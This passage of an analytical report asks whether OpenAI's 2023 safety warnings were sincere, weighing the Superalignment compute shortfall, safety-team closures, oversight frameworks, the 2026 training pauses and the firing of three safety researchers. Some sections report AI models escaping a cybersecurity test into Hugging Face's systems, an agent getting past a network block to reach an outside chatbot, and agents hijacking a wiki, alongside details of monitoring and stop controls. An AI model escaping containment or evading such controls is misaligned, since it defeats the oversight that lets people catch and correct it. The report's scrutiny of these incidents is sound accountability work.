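In January 2026, Sources reported that the court had unsealed thousands of pages from the lawsuit, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley. The Verge (2026) listed the exhibits as they came out during the trial, including Murati's texts from the weekend of the crisis and the employees' letter. But the case was about promises to Musk, and many of the exhibits date from OpenAI's early years, long before the disputes over GPT-4.

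The documents that would help most with the dismissal are still missing from public view.

- The full Sutskever memo. The public knows it mainly from section headings and sentences that lawyers read aloud. The screenshots about the DSB matter most, because they may contain Altman's own words.
- The memo about Brockman. Musk's lawyers won an order for Sutskever to hand it over, but giving a document to the other side doesn't make it public.
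- Complete depositions. One published excerpt of Sutskever's has 27 pages from a transcript that runs past page 350. Fuller versions would show the questions that came before the best-known answers, and whether a witness was remembering an event or agreeing with an article.
- The DSB's records. Its approvals, with dates, would show which GPT-4 features had passed review when Altman spoke to the board, and when the DSB looked at GPT-4 Turbo.
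- Board minutes, emails and notes. These could show what Altman said about the three features and whether he mentioned the Indian test. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that directors had swapped notes on their talks with Altman about removing Toner, and those notes would be better evidence than anyone's memory of the conversations.
- WilmerHale's interview notes and briefing materials. They date from before most of the witnesses had given a public version of events.

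D'Angelo's account would be almost as useful as the documents. He attended the board meetings, probably asked Sutskever for the screenshots, voted to dismiss Altman and then stayed on the board that endorsed him. He is the only one of the three independent directors not listed in Sources among the witnesses with unsealed depositions. He could say which of the old board's complaints he still believed in March 2024, and why he no longer thought they justified replacing Altman.

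## Public warnings and private conduct: what can be inferred about priorities

Even complete DSB records and board minutes would not settle whether OpenAI's leaders meant their public warnings about AI. In the spring and summer of 2023, Altman warned Congress that AI could do great harm and signed a statement about human extinction, and OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on preventing it. Former directors and executives say he gave colleagues false information about safety reviews both before and after those months.

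### The warnings

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (CBS News, 2023). He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added, "It's why we started the company" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI*, 2023).

Altman (2023) was more specific in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He asked the government to consider licensing or registering AI models above a certain level of capability, and said companies should test such models internally and externally before releasing them. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and would be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models. He also presented OpenAI's nonprofit control and mostly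 independent board as safeguards, and said the nonprofit's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

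That spring, Altman claimed that AI is dangerous and that OpenAI was well set up to deal with the danger. He could have sincerely believed the first claim and oversold the second. Nearly all the evidence from the board crisis concerns the second. Altman told senators that OpenAI's independent board was a safeguard, but by Toner's account, that board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter less than six months earlier.

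### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that such systems might arrive within the decade, that nobody yet knew how to control them, and that they "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". It gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work.

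Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. A chip running a safety experiment can't train a new product or serve customers at the same time. Leike said that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

*Decoding Intentions*, the paper on costly signals that Toner co-wrote, helps to rank these statements as evidence of sincerity. Altman gave up very little by testifying and signing a one-sentence statement. The promise of compute carried an instalment cost, meaning one that falls due over time, so it is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that OpenAI went on to provide the compute.

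### Three readings

There are three plausible ways to read what OpenAI's leaders said in 2023.

- Conviction: they believed the warnings and acted on them.
- Compromise: they believed the warnings, but when safety got in the way of speed, or of their control over the company, speed or control often won.
- Publicity: the warnings served mainly to impress regulators, staff or investors.

A leader who compromises on safety may be acting on his beliefs rather than from weak will. If he thinks dangerous AI is coming whatever he does, he may decide that the safest outcome is for his own company to build it first. He would then race to do so, and resist a board that might slow him down, partly because he takes the danger seriously.

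The readings lead to different expectations about what the leaders would do.

| Situation | Conviction | Compromise | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work that outsiders can't see | Leaders pay for it. | Leaders pay for it until it delays something they want. | Leaders pay for very little of it. |
| Resources promised in public | They arrive, or leaders explain the delay. | They arrive late or in part, after losing out to urgent projects. | Nobody ever budgeted for them. |
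| Oversight by the board | Leaders keep directors well informed, because they might be wrong themselves. | Leaders accept it in principle and resist it when it constrains them. | Leaders keep up the appearance of it. |
| A serious accident | Work stops until the company understands and fixes the problem. | Work stops for a while, at real cost. | Work stops for as long as outsiders are paying attention. |

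The warnings fit all three readings. A chief executive would have asked for licensing whether he was frightened, wanted to look responsible, or expected licences to burden smaller rivals. The Superalignment announcement also fits all three, because it ended by inviting machine learning researchers to apply, and a large research budget would attract them whatever OpenAI's leaders privately believed.

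The long testing period for GPT-4 helps a little more in choosing between the readings. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, so by Altman's figure testing must have begun by September 2022, before ChatGPT drew Congress's interest to the company. Leaders who cared only about their audience would have had less reason to wait. But OpenAI was also improving the product during those months, so the long testing period is modest evidence against the publicity reading.

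OpenAI's leaders seem to have believed different things. Sutskever was reportedly spending half his time on safety and talking about a bunker, which fits well with the view that he sincerely believed the public warnings. The argument is mostly about Altman and the decisions the executives made together.

### What GPT-4 Turbo can and can't reveal

According to Murati's sworn account, Altman misinformed her about whether the lawyers wanted a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. This is very weak evidence about whether he believed his own public warnings. The public had been using the original GPT-4 for months, so he might have thought a review of the cheaper version was a formality he could skip, whether he feared superintelligence or thought all talk of extinction was nonsense.

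It is much better evidence of how Altman treated procedure. A company sets up safety reviews so that the person who wants to release a model isn't the only judge of its risks. If that person can skip the review whenever they feel sure a model is harmless, nobody else will have checked the model when they are wrong. A company has to make a habit of following its reviews even for dull products, because it can't always tell in advance which product will turn out to be dangerous.

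Altman, however, promised the senators that OpenAI would become more cautious as its models became more capable, and what happened with GPT-4 cannot fully test that promise. The company's conduct since then is a better test, particularly in 2026, when it had models that OpenAI itself considered dangerous.

### What happened to the promised compute

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but these sources said executives routinely turned the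 team's requests down.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. At an even 5 percent a year, the team should have received a little over 4 percent by the time it closed:

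5% × (10.4 months ÷ 12 months) ≈ 4.3%

Tech Brew, summarising the *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That is less than half of what an even schedule required. It would have met the schedule that left most of the compute to the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team long before then.

The 1 to 2 percent in the summary is a share of an unspecified total, which could change the comparison. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If its total compute had since tripled, for example, 2 percent of the new total would equal 6 percent of the July 2023 total, more than an even schedule required.

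OpenAI could also have argued from its own wording that work outside the Superalignment team might count. In one passage it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But Kahn got no reply from the company, and the team's members evidently thought the compute had been promised to them. Leaders determined to keep the promise would probably have decided in the first quarter how to measure it.

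Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five backed Leike's account and said access got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The first version fits the compromise reading, because it suggests that safety research had depended on one powerful advocate and got less compute once he was gone. A shortage from the start would be somewhat better evidence for the publicity reading, although any new team might have to wait a quarter or two for chips that other projects were already using.

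The refusals can't all be attributed to Altman. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that its requests had been denied, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn's questions. Murati had supplied much of the evidence about Altman's dishonesty over a safety review, and if the sources are right, she was also helping to withhold compute from OpenAI's best-known safety project. She may have had too few chips for everyone. Her involvement supports treating the shortfall as a choice by the company's leadership rather than one man's deception.

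Leike wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Altman and Brockman thanked him and replied that OpenAI's safety work had to keep up as each new model raised the stakes. They favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on future ones. People who fear superintelligence can reasonably hold this view. But in July 2023 OpenAI had said that existing methods would not work on superintelligence and that it needed breakthroughs. Altman and Brockman did not explain what had changed.

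### The closing of the safety teams

Later in 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, especially the risk that a few companies would control most of the technology. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, told jurors in *Musk v. Altman* that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there. She thought it would struggle to achieve its mission "without that kind of work", according to The Mendocino Voice. The newspaper also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but this is probably a mistake, because Kahn reported the closure when it happened in May.

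OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of compute, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, implying that products pay for the mission. She agreed that commercial products needed the compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Neither side could prove its point in a few questions. The answer depends on whether safety research requires access to the most advanced models, which somebody has to pay for. If it doesn't, OpenAI could have done the work more cheaply.

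OpenAI gave members of both teams the chance to look for other jobs in the company. Closing a team is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people may continue the same work under another manager. Campbell looked for such a job but found none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. OpenAI's safety spending before and after the closures would be more informative, but the company hasn't published those figures.

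A third reorganisation is disputed. In a statement for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, OpenAI said that it was setting up a Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for each kind of risk all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. The two sides seem to agree that separate people now handle biological risks and cybersecurity, but to disagree about whether those people still form a team.

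Some former employees decided that OpenAI had never been sincere. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, told the court in April 2025 that OpenAI's charter, its published principles, had been a "smoke screen" to "attract and retain idealistic talent". *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov had much of his savings in OpenAI shares and stood to lose money if Musk won, which makes him more credible. But he was inferring the leaders' motives. He believed Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company, and concluded that Altman was probably lying about the charter too. Altman has said that he didn't know about the relevant terms and was embarrassed by them. OpenAI responded to the court filing by saying that its nonprofit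 was staying and its mission would not change.

### New committees and an old dependence

OpenAI added layers of oversight while it was closing teams. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different departments recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs before release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

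This arrangement is clearer than anything known about the DSB, and leaders who wanted only the appearance of safety could have left lines of authority vague. But executives still make the final decision, and the directors on the committee depend largely on management to tell them what the reviewers found. An executive who misreported a recommendation could mislead the committee much as the former directors say Altman misled them. The framework protects against that only if the Safety Advisory Group can report directly to the committee and does so.

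### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run.

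OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the fifth of its total compute that the company promised in 2023. OpenAI also acknowledged that before July it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on those it thought riskiest. That was a notable gap for a company that had warned three years earlier about AI "going rogue", and the compromise reading explains it better than conviction does.

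A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

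In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm about a critical security breach within 30 minutes. If the September alert was about such a breach, they missed the target by about two hours. The company did publish the timings. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

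The pause was a large response to a small incident, and it interrupted the company's most valuable work. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Altman had promised the Senate this kind of conduct.

The circumstances also fit the publicity reading. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the delay came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over how people could misuse its models. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed to. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary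 pause with rival companies. Siddiqui also reported that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing training if it can use some of the training chips to serve customers, though nobody has reported that OpenAI did this.

Astra was already on sale by then. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. The rating meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company said it had strengthened the safeguards for release. Leaders acting purely on conviction might have waited longer to sell such a model. But the formal safety procedure did lead to expensive precautions. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical,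 it began monitoring all use of the model with tools, not only training and tests. There is no report of anyone trying to get round the procedure.

Since then OpenAI has again asked for rules that bind everyone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls on governments to impose security requirements and supports collective action to control the pace of development. According to an AI-assisted summary of a later company post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The compromise reading relies on the same argument, which may well be correct but is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going until its rivals stop.

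### Safety cases and the reporting of failures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are under control. Aviation and nuclear power use them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and said that companies should have to produce such documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they were not yet a requirement.

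OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is firmer. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Under a rule like that, Altman and Murati could not have argued in 2023 about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

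The November document also addresses the kind of failure the old directors complained about. They heard of the breach in the Indian test only because an employee happened to mention it. Under the document, any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. A formal route is an improvement, though a group of company insiders still makes the final decision.

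OpenAI had reason to change its practice after heavy criticism for slow disclosure, especially over its agents' hijacking of a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had. It has conceded that it needs clearer standards, and by early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that month, included some of the escape routes that its testing agents had found. These are promising signs, but the November rules are too new for anyone to know whether OpenAI will follow them when a valuable release is at stake.

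### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the time the September pause ended, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", while they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says he was told, though never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI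 had given her that access for recruiting and that she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and warned that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI.

OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its policies on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, and it has not published its specific reasons. Nolan, citing Bloomberg, says the shared information included infrastructure details, which an AI company has good reason to protect. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, did not think any law he knew of protected disclosures to a private safety group, but he did not judge whether OpenAI had acted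 rightly.

The dismissals are weak evidence of how much OpenAI values safety if its account is accurate, since a company that takes safety very seriously would also punish careless handling of secrets. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for being too open with an outside investigator it had invited in. That would resemble the former directors' complaint about Altman, because managers were again limiting what an overseer could learn. The public can't yet tell which account is accurate. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and nothing reported so far shows what part Altman played.

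### Whether later conduct is evidence about 2023

Altman's conduct in 2026 can't show what he believed in 2023, which is a serious objection to using any of this as a check on the warnings. He may have been sincere before the Senate and become more relaxed as each new model failed to cause a disaster. Or he may have been insincere in 2023 and come to believe the warnings after his company's models broke into another company. According to Tech Brew, he told *The New Yorker* in 2026 that his "vibes" were out of step with much traditional thinking on AI safety, but he wasn't describing his views three years earlier. OpenAI also had a different board, legal structure and many different executives by then, and much of its conduct was not his personal choice.

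We can infer people's priorities from their repeated choices, much as economists infer shoppers' preferences from what they buy. A single refusal to give the Superalignment team chips might have meant only that OpenAI was short of them that week. Refusals that continue through several quarterly budgets are harder to explain that way, and they show that the leaders valued something else more than the safety research they had promised to support.

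The reply is strongest for choices made soon after the promise by the people who made it, and the compute decisions of 2023 and 2024 fit that description fairly well. A real break-in and considerable political pressure came between the promise and the pauses of 2026, so the pauses are much better evidence about OpenAI's present leadership than about what Altman meant in 2023.

Leaders' conduct can make their priorities clear without showing what they believe. A smoker who warns his children about cigarettes may be entirely sincere and still smoke every day. Similarly, the compute shortfall counts against the view that the leaders believed their warnings and acted on them. But it does little to show whether they believed the warnings and compromised or issued them for publicity, since a shortfall would be expected in either case.

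On balance, the compromise reading fits the evidence best. Concern for appearances alone doesn't easily explain the months spent testing GPT-4 or the expensive precautions of 2026, but the missing compute and the treatment of the old board suggest that the leaders did not consistently act on their warnings. The publicity reading may still be right about the compute promise. OpenAI's internal budgets from the second half of 2023 would be the best evidence. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of the compute and executives later cut it, the promise was probably sincere when OpenAI made it. If OpenAI never budgeted for it, Markov's description would be hard to dispute.
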